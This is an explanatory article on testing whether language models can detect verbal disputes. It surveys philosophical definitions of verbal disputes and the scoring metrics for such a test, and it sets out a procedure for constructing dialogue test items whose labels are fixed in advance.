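# Testing whether language models can detect and resolve verbal disputes

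## What a verbal dispute is and what a model would have to do

A verbal dispute arises wholly because the parties mean different things by some word. They agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them, though they seem to disagree about the world. The standard example in philosophy is a story William James told in *What Pragmatism Means*, the second lecture of his *Pragmatism* (1907).

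James came back from a walk to find a camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man on the other side tries to see it by running round the tree, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James to break the tie. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, the man does go round it. If they mean being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Most of the campers accepted this, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round".

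A substantive dispute, unlike a verbal one, remains when the parties use every word in the same sense. The University of Hong Kong's tutorial *Verbal disputes* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Distinguishing two senses of "capital" would not settle their disagreement, because one of them has a fact wrong.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions. Anyone can give one a transcript of the campers' argument and ask what the campers really disagree about. A good answer would do for them what James did. A bad answer could describe a real disagreement as a quibble over a word, which is probably worse than no answer.

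### Chalmers's definition

The squirrel is an easy case, and a test needs a definition that also covers harder ones. The philosopher David Chalmers offers such a definition in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). When one party asserts a sentence and the other rejects it, their dispute is "broadly verbal" if they disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what some expression in it means.

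The disagreement about meaning can be tacit, so none of the campers needs to have had a theory of "round". It can also be about what a word means in the wider community, which covers the campers who wanted plain English. If they were right that English has exactly one meaning for "go round", then one side was mistaken about English. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, since the two sides agree about everything the man and the squirrel did. Under some rival definitions, it would not be verbal.

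In Chalmers's sense of "meaning", two people can mean the same thing by a word even if they apply it to different things. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer, for example, can still mean the same thing by "murderer". A dispute must also be linked to the word in the right way to count as verbal. If a quarrel over a word makes two colleagues hate each other, and they then contradict each other about everything out of spite, the quarrel has caused the later disputes but has not made them verbal.

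A dispute is partly rather than wholly verbal when a difference of meaning and a difference about the facts or values both contribute to it. Chalmers suspects that a great many disputes in philosophy are partly verbal. The opposite of a verbal dispute is a hidden disagreement, in which people use the same words, seem to agree, and don't notice that they differ. Hidden disagreements are harder to find because nobody is arguing.

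Under this definition, whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what the parties believe. "The man goes round the squirrel" starts a verbal dispute between James's campers, but it would start a substantive one between two people who agree that the man went round some animal and disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. A test item therefore has to show the model enough of what each party believes, because a bare sentence or a pair of contradictory one-liners has no right answer.

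In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers gives a rough check for whether a dispute is verbal, which is whether the parties would agree on the sentence if they came to agree on the meaning of the word. Agreeing on what "planet" means would probably end an argument over whether Pluto is one, but people can agree on what "killed" means and still argue about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

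### Verbal disputes that still matter

A verbal dispute can matter. In an example from the University of Hong Kong tutorial, two teachers argue about which of their pupils is the best student. One means the pupil with the highest average grade, and the other means the pupil with the most A grades. Once they see this, they can agree that Cindy is best in one sense and Betty in the other. But if the school has a single prize for the best student, they have to choose a sense and think about what the prize is for.

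Chalmers lists more cases like this. Whether someone has broken a law can depend on what counts as "murder", and whether someone has kept a contract can depend on what a word in it covers. "Torture" and "terrorism" carry such strong condemnation that applying them to an act can change how people treat it, even when everyone knows what happened. On Chalmers's reading, the astronomers who argued about Pluto were arguing about the best way for science and the public to use the word "planet". Philosophers call a dispute about how people should use a word a metalinguistic negotiation. The parties often don't say that they are arguing about the word.

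A model therefore has to treat "your dispute is verbal" and "you can drop your dispute" as separate advice. The teachers with one prize need to hear that they are using two standards, but telling them they have nothing to decide would not help.

### The method of elimination

The obvious way to expose a verbal dispute is to ask both parties what they mean, but this often fails because people can use a word well without being able to define it. Chalmers's method of elimination avoids definitions by barring the parties from using the word. It has three steps.

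1. Bar the disputed word. To save time, bar its undisputed synonyms and close relatives as well.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and not just verbally. Settling that sentence has to settle the original dispute at least in part.
3. Read off the result. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, except in the special case where barring the word leaves no way to state the issue at all.

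The parties to the Simpson dispute can still disagree about whether Simpson attacked his ex-wife with a knife if they stop using the word "murderer", whereas it is hard to find anything left to contest in the Pluto dispute without the word "planet". Chalmers considers a case that complicates this test. Suppose both parties let the president of the astronomical society decide what words mean, and they disagree about who the president is. Settling that would settle the argument about Pluto, even though the sentence "X is the president" doesn't contain the word "planet". Chalmers rules such sentences out because they bear on the dispute only through what the word means. A model that listed every question whose answer might end an argument would need the same rule.

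*Taboo Your Words* (2008), by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents a less formal version of the idea and predates Chalmers's article. In it, two characters argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and the other says that it produces no auditory experiences, and both claims can be true. If "acoustic vibrations" then causes a similar problem, they can ban that term too.

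To apply the method to the squirrel, we bar "go round", along with "circle", "orbit" and "encircle", and look for a sentence the campers still dispute. Both sides accept that the man was north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that the squirrel kept its belly towards him. Both deny that he ever stood behind its back. They also agree on the man's speed and the width of the trunk. We find no sentence they dispute, so the dispute was verbal.

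The result changes if the campers disagree about what happened. Suppose one camper thinks the squirrel tired and fell behind, so that the man saw its back, and another thinks it kept pace. They then disagree about the sentence about the squirrel's back, and if they mean the same thing by "go round", their dispute is substantive. Or suppose one camper has the compass sense in mind and believes the man completed the lap, while another has the front-and-back sense in mind and believes he gave up halfway. Their dispute is only partly verbal, because they differ over both the word and how far the man ran, and a model would have to identify both differences.

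Chalmers offers this method as a heuristic and says it is not a "wholly mechanical procedure". The second step is to find a sentence about which the parties disagree *nonverbally*, but whether a disagreement is verbal is what the method is supposed to determine. In practice, one moves from an unclear case towards clearer ones, barring more words along the way, until the answer is plain. This takes judgement at each step, and it takes persistence, because "there is no such sentence" usually means "I looked and didn't find one". A model that gave up after trying three sentences would wrongly classify many disputes as verbal.

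### Four skills

James made the squirrel look like a single flash of insight, but diagnosing a verbal dispute takes at least four skills, and a model could have some of them without the others:

1. noticing that the parties use a word in two senses;
2. judging whether the dispute depends on that difference;
3. restating both sides without the word;
4. finding what disagreement remains, if any.

Two people can use a word in different senses and still have a substantive dispute, so a model that notices the two senses must still judge whether the dispute is verbal. Suppose Ana and Ben argue about whether the café by their office is cheap. Ana calls a café cheap if it charges less than the others on the street, where lunch costs about eight euros. Ben calls a café cheap if lunch costs less than five. A model would be right to point out that they use the word in two senses. But Ana believes that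 lunch at this café costs four euros, which is cheap in both senses, and Ben believes that it costs twelve, which is cheap in neither. Adopting either definition would not end their disagreement, but seeing a menu with either price on it would. Their dispute is therefore substantive, and a model that called it verbal because of the two senses would be over-diagnosing, which means calling a substantive dispute merely verbal.

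If the menu listed a price of six euros, Ana and Ben would both be surprised, and their argument would change. Ana would still say that the café is cheap and Ben would still say that it isn't, but they would now disagree only because they define "cheap" differently. The word is equally ambiguous in both versions, so a model that gives the same diagnosis for both has identified the ambiguity but not how it affects the disagreement.

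Much research covers skills close to noticing a verbal dispute. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) found in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that the best models now choose the right sense of a word about 95% of the time when given its context and a list of dictionary senses. Noticing a dispute is a very different task, because nobody supplies the list and there are two writers instead of one. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gets closer to the difficulty. Contracts often give familiar words special meanings, and in the paper's contract tests a language model got a question about trademarks wrong without the contract's definition and right once it saw the definition. But following a definition is a different ability from recognising that one is missing. Definitions are nearly always missing in a verbal dispute, so a test that gives the model both senses at the start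 doesn't measure whether it can notice the dispute.

It also matters whether anyone has told the model to look for a verbal dispute. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten fairly old models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised many of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the same models nearly always answered directly, and even those most inclined to ask what the user meant did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Each question came from a single user and not from a dispute, but it is easy to imagine a model that can diagnose the squirrel case on request but just takes a side when it joins the campers' conversation.

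A term-free restatement states one side's claim without the disputed word or its near-synonyms. "The man encircled the squirrel" fails because "encircled" is a near-synonym of the disputed word. "The man never saw the squirrel" avoids the word but isn't what either side claimed. After restating the claims, the model has to identify any disagreement that remains. The right answer is "nothing" for the campers and the price of lunch for Ana and Ben. A model that always reports a disagreement, in order to be helpful, will invent one for the campers.

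Restatements and remaining disagreements are free text, which researchers often grade with a model judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. Su and Cardie used one to sort replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. Deciding whether a restatement keeps the speaker's meaning is a much harder task.

### Precision, recall, F1 and false positive rate

Judging whether a dispute is verbal is easier to score, because the model's answer is a label that one can compare with an answer key, the set of labels the test's designer considers correct. Suppose three models take a test of 40 disputes, of which 10 are verbal and 30 are substantive according to the key.

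| Model | Verbal disputes it called verbal (of 10) | Substantive disputes it called verbal (of 30) | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 57% | 0% |
| Eager | 8 | 6 | 57% | 80% | 67% | 20% |
| Always answers "verbal" | 10 | 30 | 25% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Recall is the share of verbal disputes that the model caught. The eager model caught 8 of 10, so its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of its "verbal" verdicts that were correct. It gave that verdict 14 times and was right 8 times, so its precision is 57%. The false positive rate, which measures over-diagnosis, is the share of substantive disputes that the model wrongly called verbal. Here it is 6 of 30, or 20%.

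F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. The model that always answers "verbal" has perfect recall but an F1 of only 40%.

The eager model has a higher F1 score than the cautious one, but it may not be the better choice, because it classified six substantive disputes as verbal and the cautious model never made that mistake. F1 also doesn't count the substantive disputes a model classified correctly, which is a reason to report the false positive rate next to it.

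Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of disputes in the test. If the same eager model is given 90 substantive disputes instead of 30, it still catches 8 of the 10 verbal ones and still misjudges 20% of the substantive ones, which is now 18 disputes. Its precision falls from 57% to 31% and its F1 from 67% to 44%, while its recall and false positive rate stay the same. Verbal disputes may well be rarer in real conversation than in a test, and if they are, a model's precision on the test will overstate its precision in real conversation.

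In real models, higher recall does come with more false positives. Most of the models Su and Cardie tested recognised ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60 to 80% of them, but did noticeably worse on clear questions, many of which they also called ambiguous. GPT-4, by contrast, was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but caught only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Averaging the scores for both kinds of question would have hidden this difference.

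There is also some evidence that spotting ambiguous words is not enough. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write questions that would expose hidden disagreements in meetings. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 49.5% when it wrote the questions directly, but only 9.7% when it had to pick out ambiguous phrases first. The difference was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.0% directly and 39.9% with the extra step.

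The made-up test leaves out partly verbal disputes because its answer key has only two labels. A designer could add a third label and calculate precision and recall for each. Counting partly verbal disputes as verbal would be simpler, but it would accept some wrong answers. If the two campers disagreed about the meaning of "go round" and also about whether the man finished his lap, a model that told them they only disagree about a word would get full marks despite missing their disagreement about the lap.

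## What the theories of verbal disputes imply for an answer key

A model's score on the made-up test of 40 disputes depends on the answer key, and the key depends on how "verbal dispute" is defined. Chalmers's definition is one guide to the labels, but other philosophers have proposed definitions that lead to different labels for some disputes. Chalmers doesn't think that exactly one definition is right, and *Diagnosing Verbal Disputes* (Dahlberg, 2016) reports his warning that arguing over the right one would probably start a verbal dispute about the expression "verbal dispute". A test designer still has to pick one in order to mark a model's answers right or wrong.

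On the simplest definition, a dispute is verbal when the disputed sentence expresses different claims for the two parties and they agree about both claims. Cohnitz (2020) quotes a counterexample from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. Fozzy, an American, says more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native German speaker, says there are far fewer. Guido thinks the English "billion" means the same as the German "Billion", which is a million million. But he is speaking English and intends to use its words as other speakers do. On standard theories of meaning, his sentence is therefore about thousands of millions, like Fozzy's, and contradicts it. The simplest definition makes this a substantive dispute, even though the two men have the same idea of how many people there are.

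### Balcerak Jackson and Jenkins on what a dispute is about

Balcerak Jackson classifies disputes by the question each party is trying to answer. A dispute is genuine if the parties give conflicting answers to the same question, and merely verbal if there is no such question. Fozzy and Guido's dispute is merely verbal because Fozzy is answering whether more than seven thousand million people live on earth, while Guido is answering whether more than seven million million do. Vermeulen, in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, reaches a similar result by looking at speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to convey with a sentence, even if its dictionary meaning is different.

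Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, defines a merely verbal dispute as a sincere dispute in which two people do not disagree about the subject matter and only appear to because they use some piece of language differently. Cohnitz explains why the dispute must be sincere. Two actors can contradict each other on stage without disagreeing about anything, even when they use their words in the same way.

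Both definitions give the right label for "billion", but they share a weakness. Kocurek points out in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* that it is hard to say what counts as a topic. Two people who argue about Pluto could be giving opposite answers to the question "Is Pluto a planet?", so they would share a question and their dispute wouldn't be verbal. By that reasoning, no dispute would ever be verbal. To get the expected label, the labeller has to replace the question with more exact ones, such as whether Pluto is round and whether it has cleared its orbit of other objects. The labeller therefore has to make the difficult judgement before applying either definition.

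The kangaroo example in Miranda Vilchis's *More than merely verbal disputes* (2021) is especially awkward for Jenkins's theory. One person thinks of a kangaroo as an Australian mammal with powerful hind legs and a strong tail. Another person's concept includes all of this and also being a marsupial. If they argue about whether kangaroos are marsupials, the difference between their concepts suggests that the dispute is verbal. But they are talking about the same animals, and they could settle it by looking for a pouch. A test designer who gives two characters different definitions could easily produce a case like this by accident.

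A verbal dispute can be about a nontrivial question. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, separates whether a dispute is verbal from whether its question is trivial. Whether the pope is a bachelor depends on whether the word means "unmarried man" or "unmarried man who is eligible for marriage". If neither meaning is better, the question seems trivial, even between people who understand each other perfectly. The size of the world's population is not a trivial question, yet Fozzy and Guido's dispute about it is verbal. Annotators who go by how pointless an argument feels will therefore get some labels wrong.

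### Hirsch and the principle of charity

For the philosopher Eli Hirsch, a dispute is verbal if, on the correct interpretation, each party would agree that the other speaks the truth in their own language. A person's "own language" is the language a community would speak if everyone in it used words as that person does. Dahlberg gives the example of Marc and Laura, who are looking at an appletini, a drink made with vodka and apple liquor. Laura calls any drink with liquor in a V-shaped glass a martini, while Marc uses the word only for gin with a splash of vermouth. Both can accept that "There is a martini on the table" would be true in a community of Lauras and false in a community of Marcs.

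To work out what such a community would mean, Hirsch uses a principle of charity, which says that, other things being equal, an interpreter should prefer the interpretation that makes people's assertions true, or at least reasonable. Without limits, this principle would make almost every dispute verbal. An interpreter could make "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true by taking "capital" to mean "largest city". Hirsch limits the principle by looking at what people take back. In Dahlberg's example, a person sees a pig-shaped rocket, calls it a flying pig, and retracts this after a closer look, so the interpreter should count the original sentence as false. The person who is wrong about Sydney would presumably back down after checking an encyclopedia, so that dispute is substantive. James's campers would have nothing to take back, however long they watched the squirrel. This limit is probably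 the most useful part of Hirsch's account for a test designer, who can write down what each party would say after learning the facts.

Hirsch's main interest is ontology, the part of philosophy that deals with what exists. Some ontologists hold that only things without parts exist, so they deny that there are tables and say there are only "simples arranged tablewise". Others hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing, so they accept tables and also an object made up of the Eiffel Tower and somebody's left ear. The second side will say "There is a table" exactly when the first will say "There are simples arranged tablewise". Hirsch concludes that the two sentences are true in the same circumstances, each in its own side's language, so both sides speak truly and their dispute is verbal.

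The ontologists insist that their dispute isn't verbal. They say they are asking what exists in the most fundamental sense, and that they all mean the same thing by "exist". A charitable interpreter can take them to be right about tables or right about their own dispute, but not both. Kocurek, in *Modeling Metadisputes*, describes a stalemate in which those who call the dispute verbal and those who deny it both appeal to charity, and both have to conclude that ontologists are mistaken about something.

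Hirsch holds that the dispute about what exists is verbal. Dahlberg objects that this dispute depends on others, such as how to explain the way objects change over time. If those are substantive, the dispute about existence is too. If they are verbal, the ontologists who say that tables exist are relying on a false assumption, so Hirsch can no longer interpret both sides as speaking truly.

For some of these cases, Cohnitz would add the label "deep conceptual disagreement" to "verbal", "partly verbal" and "substantive". Cohnitz uses an example from Chalmers in which there are two apples on a table and nothing else. Humans count two objects, but Martians count three because they also count the pair of apples as an object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But each side might still insist that its own count gives the objects that *really* exist, because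 its concept of existence is too basic to break down any further. On this view, the humans and Martians are talking past each other, but their dispute isn't merely verbal, because no new vocabulary would resolve it.

### Rott's four principles

The philosopher Hans Rott shows in *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) that sensible rules for sorting disputes can conflict. He considers one speaker who asserts a sentence and another who denies it, and asks how anyone could find out whether they really disagree or just have different concepts. Four plausible principles for deciding this turn out to be incompatible. Anyone who sorts disputes has to give up at least one of them, so a designer can't avoid choosing a theory by following them all.

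Rott's example is whether Sarai lied in Genesis 12. Before they enter Egypt, Abram asks his wife Sarai to say she is his sister, because he fears the Egyptians will kill him to get her. In Genesis 20, he explains that she really is his half-sister. Suppose one reader says Sarai lied, because she wanted to mislead the Egyptians, and another says she didn't, because what she said was true.

Even two rough rules of thumb conflict here. The first says that a dispute is verbal if the parties agree about everything that happened, as these readers do. The second says that people who apply a word alike in nearly every case share a concept, and can have a real disagreement about how it applies to a hard case. These readers may well agree about every other lie in the Bible, so their disagreement could be real. Genesis 12 also never reports Sarai saying the words, so a third reader could deny that she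 lied on the ground that she said nothing, which would be a disagreement about what happened.

Rott's argument depends on distinguishing "basic" claims from "interesting" ones, which Rott admits is an idealisation. The claim that Sarai said "sister" looks basic and the claim that she lied looks interesting, but the claim that she "wanted to mislead" someone could be either. Real transcripts also come without labels showing which words the parties use in the same sense.

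### Abreu Zavaleta's puzzle

One might expect a model that calls nearly everything verbal to have made a simple mistake. But the philosopher Martín Abreu Zavaleta has set out an argument that seems to support it:

1. A dispute over a sentence is more than merely verbal only if both parties take the sentence to express the same proposition. (A proposition is the claim that someone makes with a sentence, and people can make the same claim in different words.)
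2. For nearly every sentence, no two people take it to express exactly the same proposition.
3. Therefore, nearly every dispute is merely verbal.

Suppose Bob asks how tall Carla is. Anna has a recent photograph that shows Carla is about 2 metres tall, so she answers, "She's tall." Bob still thinks of Carla as the ten-year-old he once met and says, "No, she's not." When he sees the photograph, he admits that Anna was right. This looks like an ordinary disagreement about a fact.

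But "tall" requires a cutoff. Anna's might be 1.80 metres and Bob's 1.81, and many other cutoffs would fit the English word equally well, so it is very unlikely that the two use exactly the same one. Abreu Zavaleta compares them to two mercury thermometers in the same liquid, whose readings will be close but almost never identical. People also differ slightly over how much cheese makes something a quesadilla, so the problem extends beyond words like "tall". These small differences remain even among members of the same language community. If the first premise is right, Anna and Bob are having a merely verbal dispute.

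The obvious response is to weaken the first premise. Perhaps the parties don't need to have the same proposition in mind, as long as their beliefs can't both be true. Anna believes that Carla is at least as tall as Anna's cutoff, and Bob believes that Carla is shorter than Bob's cutoff. If Bob's cutoff is the higher one, both can be right, because Carla's height might lie between the two. Their beliefs conflict only if Anna's cutoff is at least as high as Bob's. If there are *n* possible cutoffs and each of them picks one at random, the probability of a conflict is

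(1 + 2 + … + *n*) / *n*² = (*n* + 1) / 2*n*

This is 67% for three cutoffs and 55% for ten, and it approaches 50% as the number of cutoffs grows. An everyday argument about someone's height would then have a roughly even chance of being merely verbal, and the people arguing would have no way to tell whether it was.

Requiring only that the two propositions be similar doesn't help much. If Carla is 1.805 metres tall, Anna can know that Carla is at least 1.80 metres tall, and Bob can know that she is not at least 1.81. The propositions are very similar, but Anna and Bob are both right, so it's unclear what they disagree about.

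### The truthmaker reply

Abreu Zavaleta's own solution is to look at the facts that make the parties' propositions true (their truthmakers) or false. On this account, a dispute is more than merely verbal if a single fact makes both propositions true, or a single fact makes both false. If Carla is 2 metres tall, that fact makes it true that she is at least 1.80 metres tall and also that she is at least 1.81. Anna and Bob's dispute is therefore real, and Bob is wrong.

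Their dispute would be merely verbal only if Carla's height fell in the one-centimetre gap between their cutoffs. If her height were equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 2.00 metres, the probability of that would be 2%.

A model that tells Anna and Bob that they mean slightly different things by "tall" is almost certainly correct, but the remark is useless to them because it is true of almost any two people. If a designer based the answer key on the first premise of the puzzle, a model could get nearly full marks by calling every dispute verbal. Under a key based on truthmakers, the same model would usually be wrong to call a dispute verbal. The designer therefore has to count a difference in meaning only if it changes the verdict on the disputed sentence.

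The truthmaker account also has an odd consequence, which Abreu Zavaleta accepts. The label depends on how the world is as well as on what the parties think. Suppose one person calls soup salty if it is at least 0.1% salt and another if it is at least 0.5%. Their dispute about whether a soup is salty is merely verbal if the soup is 0.2% salt, but not if it is 0.6% salt.

This seems wrong when the parties are mistaken about the facts. Suppose lunch at Ana and Ben's café costs six euros, but Ana believes it costs four and Ben believes it costs twelve. Six euros is cheap by Ana's standard but not by Ben's, so no fact makes both of their propositions true or both false. Their dispute therefore counts as merely verbal, even though their beliefs about the price differ by eight euros.

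Kocurek's account avoids this problem because the label depends only on what the parties believe and how they use their words. The test is to give each party the other's interpretation of the word and see whether they still disagree. The dispute is wholly verbal if the disagreement disappears both times and wholly factual if it survives both times. If it survives only once, the dispute is partly verbal. The test gives all three labels for Ana and Ben, depending on what they believe about the price:

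| Beliefs about the price of lunch | Both use Ana's standard (under €8) | Both use Ben's standard (under €5) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: €4, Ben: €12 | They disagree | They disagree | Substantive |
| Ana: €6, Ben: €6 | They agree that it is cheap | They agree that it isn't cheap | Verbal |
| Ana: €4, Ben: €6 | They agree that it is cheap | They disagree | Partly verbal |

This is close to a mechanical rule, as long as the designer knows what both parties believe and what they mean.

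The account has difficulty with cases where people defer to others about the meaning of a word. Fozzy and Guido both plan to use "billion" the way English speakers do, but Guido is wrong about how they use it. Kocurek describes two versions of the account and sees no need to choose between them. In one version, the label depends on how the parties actually interpret the word, so the dispute about "billion" is verbal. In the other, it depends on their plans for using the word. Fozzy and Guido have the same plan, so theirs is a factual dispute about how English speakers use "billion".

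A designer can avoid the problem by replacing Guido with an elderly Briton who knows that most people now use "billion" for a thousand million but deliberately sticks to the older British sense, a million million. The dispute is then verbal in both versions.

### Metalinguistic negotiation

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by a word. In a metalinguistic negotiation, they disagree about what the word *should* mean. Plunkett and Sundell therefore reject the common philosophical argument that if two people genuinely disagree about whether an act is right, they must mean the same thing by "right".

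One of their examples is whether waterboarding is torture. Suppose one person counts any treatment that causes severe suffering as torture, and another counts it only if it also causes lasting injury. They agree about what the interrogators do and what the prisoner goes through, so without the word "torture" they have nothing left to dispute about the act itself. But a great deal still depends on whose standard prevails, and they will probably find plenty to disagree about when they discuss what interrogators should be allowed to do.

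This makes it hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the dispute is verbal. The parties contradict each other only because they apply the word by different standards, which supports "yes", but they also have a real disagreement and may understand each other perfectly well, which supports "no".

Kocurek distinguishes *merely* verbal disputes from *wholly* verbal ones. A merely verbal dispute is a misunderstanding, as when one person says that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning a financial bank, and another denies it, thinking of a riverbank. A wholly verbal dispute is a disagreement over how to use a word, and the parties may know this. Two legislators who argue about whether New York should keep counting burritos as sandwiches for tax purposes understand each other's meaning. Becker, in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, similarly argues that "talking past each other" and "not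 really disagreeing" are separate phenomena with an equal claim to be called verbal disputes. An answer key could record the two separately.

Sometimes the label depends on what the parties do next. Plunkett and Sundell also discuss whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. In Abreu Zavaleta's version, two sports reporters are choosing the fifty greatest athletes of the twentieth century, and their dispute ends when they discover that they understand "athlete" differently. He counts this dispute as merely verbal. But the reporters still have to decide whether to give the horse one of the fifty places, and if they keep arguing about that, they are negotiating how to use the word.

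An objection to Plunkett and Sundell's view is that many people would deny they are arguing about a word. Interpreting them as negotiating how to use it implies that they are wrong about their own conversation. Ontologists make the same objection to Hirsch. The objection is weaker when the parties have a visible reason to care about the word, such as a law or a list with limited places, but a transcript will often omit their reasons.

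### Labels for four cases

The table below applies each definition to four disputes. The philosophers didn't discuss all of these cases, so many of the labels are inferences from their definitions. In every case, the parties agree about whatever they can describe without the disputed word. The "billion" dispute is the one with the elderly Briton, and each camper has one of James's two senses in mind. Rott has no row because the incompatibility of four principles doesn't produce labels.

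| Account | "Billion" in two senses | The squirrel | Do tables exist? | Is waterboarding torture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Verbal | Verbal | Unclear, since barring "exist" may leave no way to state the issue | Verbal, but it may still matter |
| Hirsch | Verbal | Verbal | Verbal | Verbal, if neither side would retract after learning the facts |
| Balcerak Jackson | Verbal | Verbal | Depends on whether the sides are answering the same question | Verbal if they are describing the act, but not if they are deciding what to count as torture |
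| Jenkins | Verbal | Verbal | Depends on whether the sides share a subject matter | Depends on whether the subject is the act or the use of the word |
| Abreu Zavaleta | Verbal | Verbal | Depends on which propositions the sides have in mind | Verbal, if waterboarding meets one side's standard and not the other's |
| Kocurek | Verbal | Verbal | Depends on how one interprets the ontologists' beliefs | Wholly verbal, and probably also a negotiation |

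The "billion" and squirrel cases are safe to use if the test item makes clear what each party means and that they agree about the facts. An item that left out what they mean would have the same problem as the Guido case. The one or two campers who insisted on plain English "round" also raise this problem, since they could be having a factual dispute about English.

A test also needs safe substantive disputes. The one about Sydney qualifies because both parties have the same proposition in mind. Ana and Ben's dispute, in which one believes the price is four euros and the other twelve, is safe only if the designer also fixes the real price at a value that is cheap by both standards or by neither. If the real price were six euros, the truthmaker account would label the dispute differently from the other accounts.

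Whether the waterboarding dispute should be labeled verbal depends less on the choice of theory than on what the parties are trying to decide. A test designer can specify this, for instance by making the parties two lawyers who are drafting a ban. The designer can then ask the model separately whether the parties mean different things and whether they still have something to settle.

More context may not help determine whether a dispute over the existence of tables is verbal. Kocurek suspects that whether such a dispute is verbal may itself be a matter of interpretation, and has also argued that there is no universal diagnostic test for verbal disputes. An answer key with a single correct answer for tables would mostly measure whether a model agrees with Hirsch.

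## How to build disputes whose answer is known in advance

A transcript of a real argument rarely shows everything the speakers believe and mean. A designer who invents the argument can decide these things before writing the conversation. Philosophers already do this. In an example from Knoll, two people argue about how much a billion is, and Knoll stipulates what each means by the word and that they agree on all the relevant mathematics.

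Knoll also points out that it is notoriously difficult to distinguish people who use a word differently from people who have slightly different beliefs about the subject. Someone who says that a firm didn't make a profit may have a strict standard for profit or a low estimate of the firm's sales. A listener can't always tell which, but the person who designed the dispute knows because they chose it. The designer can also decide which words the speakers use alike, and so doesn't have to work out which claims are "basic" and which are "interesting", a distinction that *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* relies on.

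### The construction rule

A planted divergence is a difference of meaning that the designer builds into a dialogue. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a sentence and a word in it. Write a definition of the word for each speaker, using only vocabulary that both speakers understand in the same way.
2. List the facts that either definition depends on, and decide what each speaker believes about them.
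3. Apply each definition to each speaker's beliefs, which gives four verdicts on the sentence.
4. Check that the speakers contradict each other when each uses their own definition. If they don't, there is no dispute.
5. Read off the label. If the speakers agree under both definitions, the dispute is verbal. If they agree under neither, it is substantive. If they agree under only one, it is partly verbal.
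6. Write a conversation from which a careful reader could work out the beliefs and definitions.

The fifth step is Kocurek's test, and because the designer has fixed all the beliefs and definitions, a short program can calculate the label.

As an illustration, suppose that Mira says, "The firm made a profit," and Tom denies it. Both know that the firm's costs were 8 million euros and that it also paid 3 million in interest and tax. Mira means profit before interest and tax, so she says yes if revenue was more than 8 million. Tom means profit after interest and tax, so he says yes only if revenue was more than 11 million. The label depends on what they believe about revenue:

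| Revenue, in millions | By Mira's definition | By Tom's definition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 10 | Both say yes | Both say no | Verbal |
| Mira believes 10, Tom 7 | Mira says yes, Tom says no | Both say no | Partly verbal |
| Mira believes 12, Tom 10 | Both say yes | Mira says yes, Tom says no | Partly verbal |
| Mira believes 12, Tom 7 | Mira says yes, Tom says no | Mira says yes, Tom says no | Substantive |

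If Mira believes the number is 10, Tom believes it is 7, and both use Mira's definition, the dispute is substantive because they disagree under the only definition either of them uses.

In one partly verbal version, Mira believes 10 and Tom believes 7, and either their different definitions or their different figures would be enough to cause the dispute. In the other, Mira believes 12 and Tom believes 10, and the dispute requires both differences, so Tom would agree with Mira if he adopted either her definition or her figure. A test with a "partly verbal" label should probably include both kinds, since a model could handle one and not the other.

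The procedure can also produce hidden disagreements, which fail the check in step 4. If Mira believes revenue was 10 million and Tom believes it was 12 million, both will say the firm made a profit, but Tom thinks the firm covered its interest and tax and Mira thinks it didn't. Liu and colleagues planted hidden disagreements in meetings.

To get a balanced test, the designer has to choose the labels first and then look for beliefs that produce them. Beliefs drawn at random would produce mostly substantive disputes. If each speaker's figure could be any whole number from 1 to 20, Mira and Tom would contradict each other in 204 of the 400 combinations. Only 9 of those disputes would be verbal, 51 partly verbal and 144 substantive.

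### Writing the conversation

A correct calculation doesn't help if the dialogue leaves out something the calculation used. In the verbal version, Mira could say that the firm took in 10 million, spent 8 million on wages and materials, and so made a profit. Tom could reply that the bank and the tax office then took another 3 million, so it didn't make a profit. A reader could still suspect that Mira had forgotten the 3 million and might change her mind now that Tom has reminded her. She needs another line to show that she had taken it into account, perhaps that the firm pays its interest and tax every year and still made a profit.

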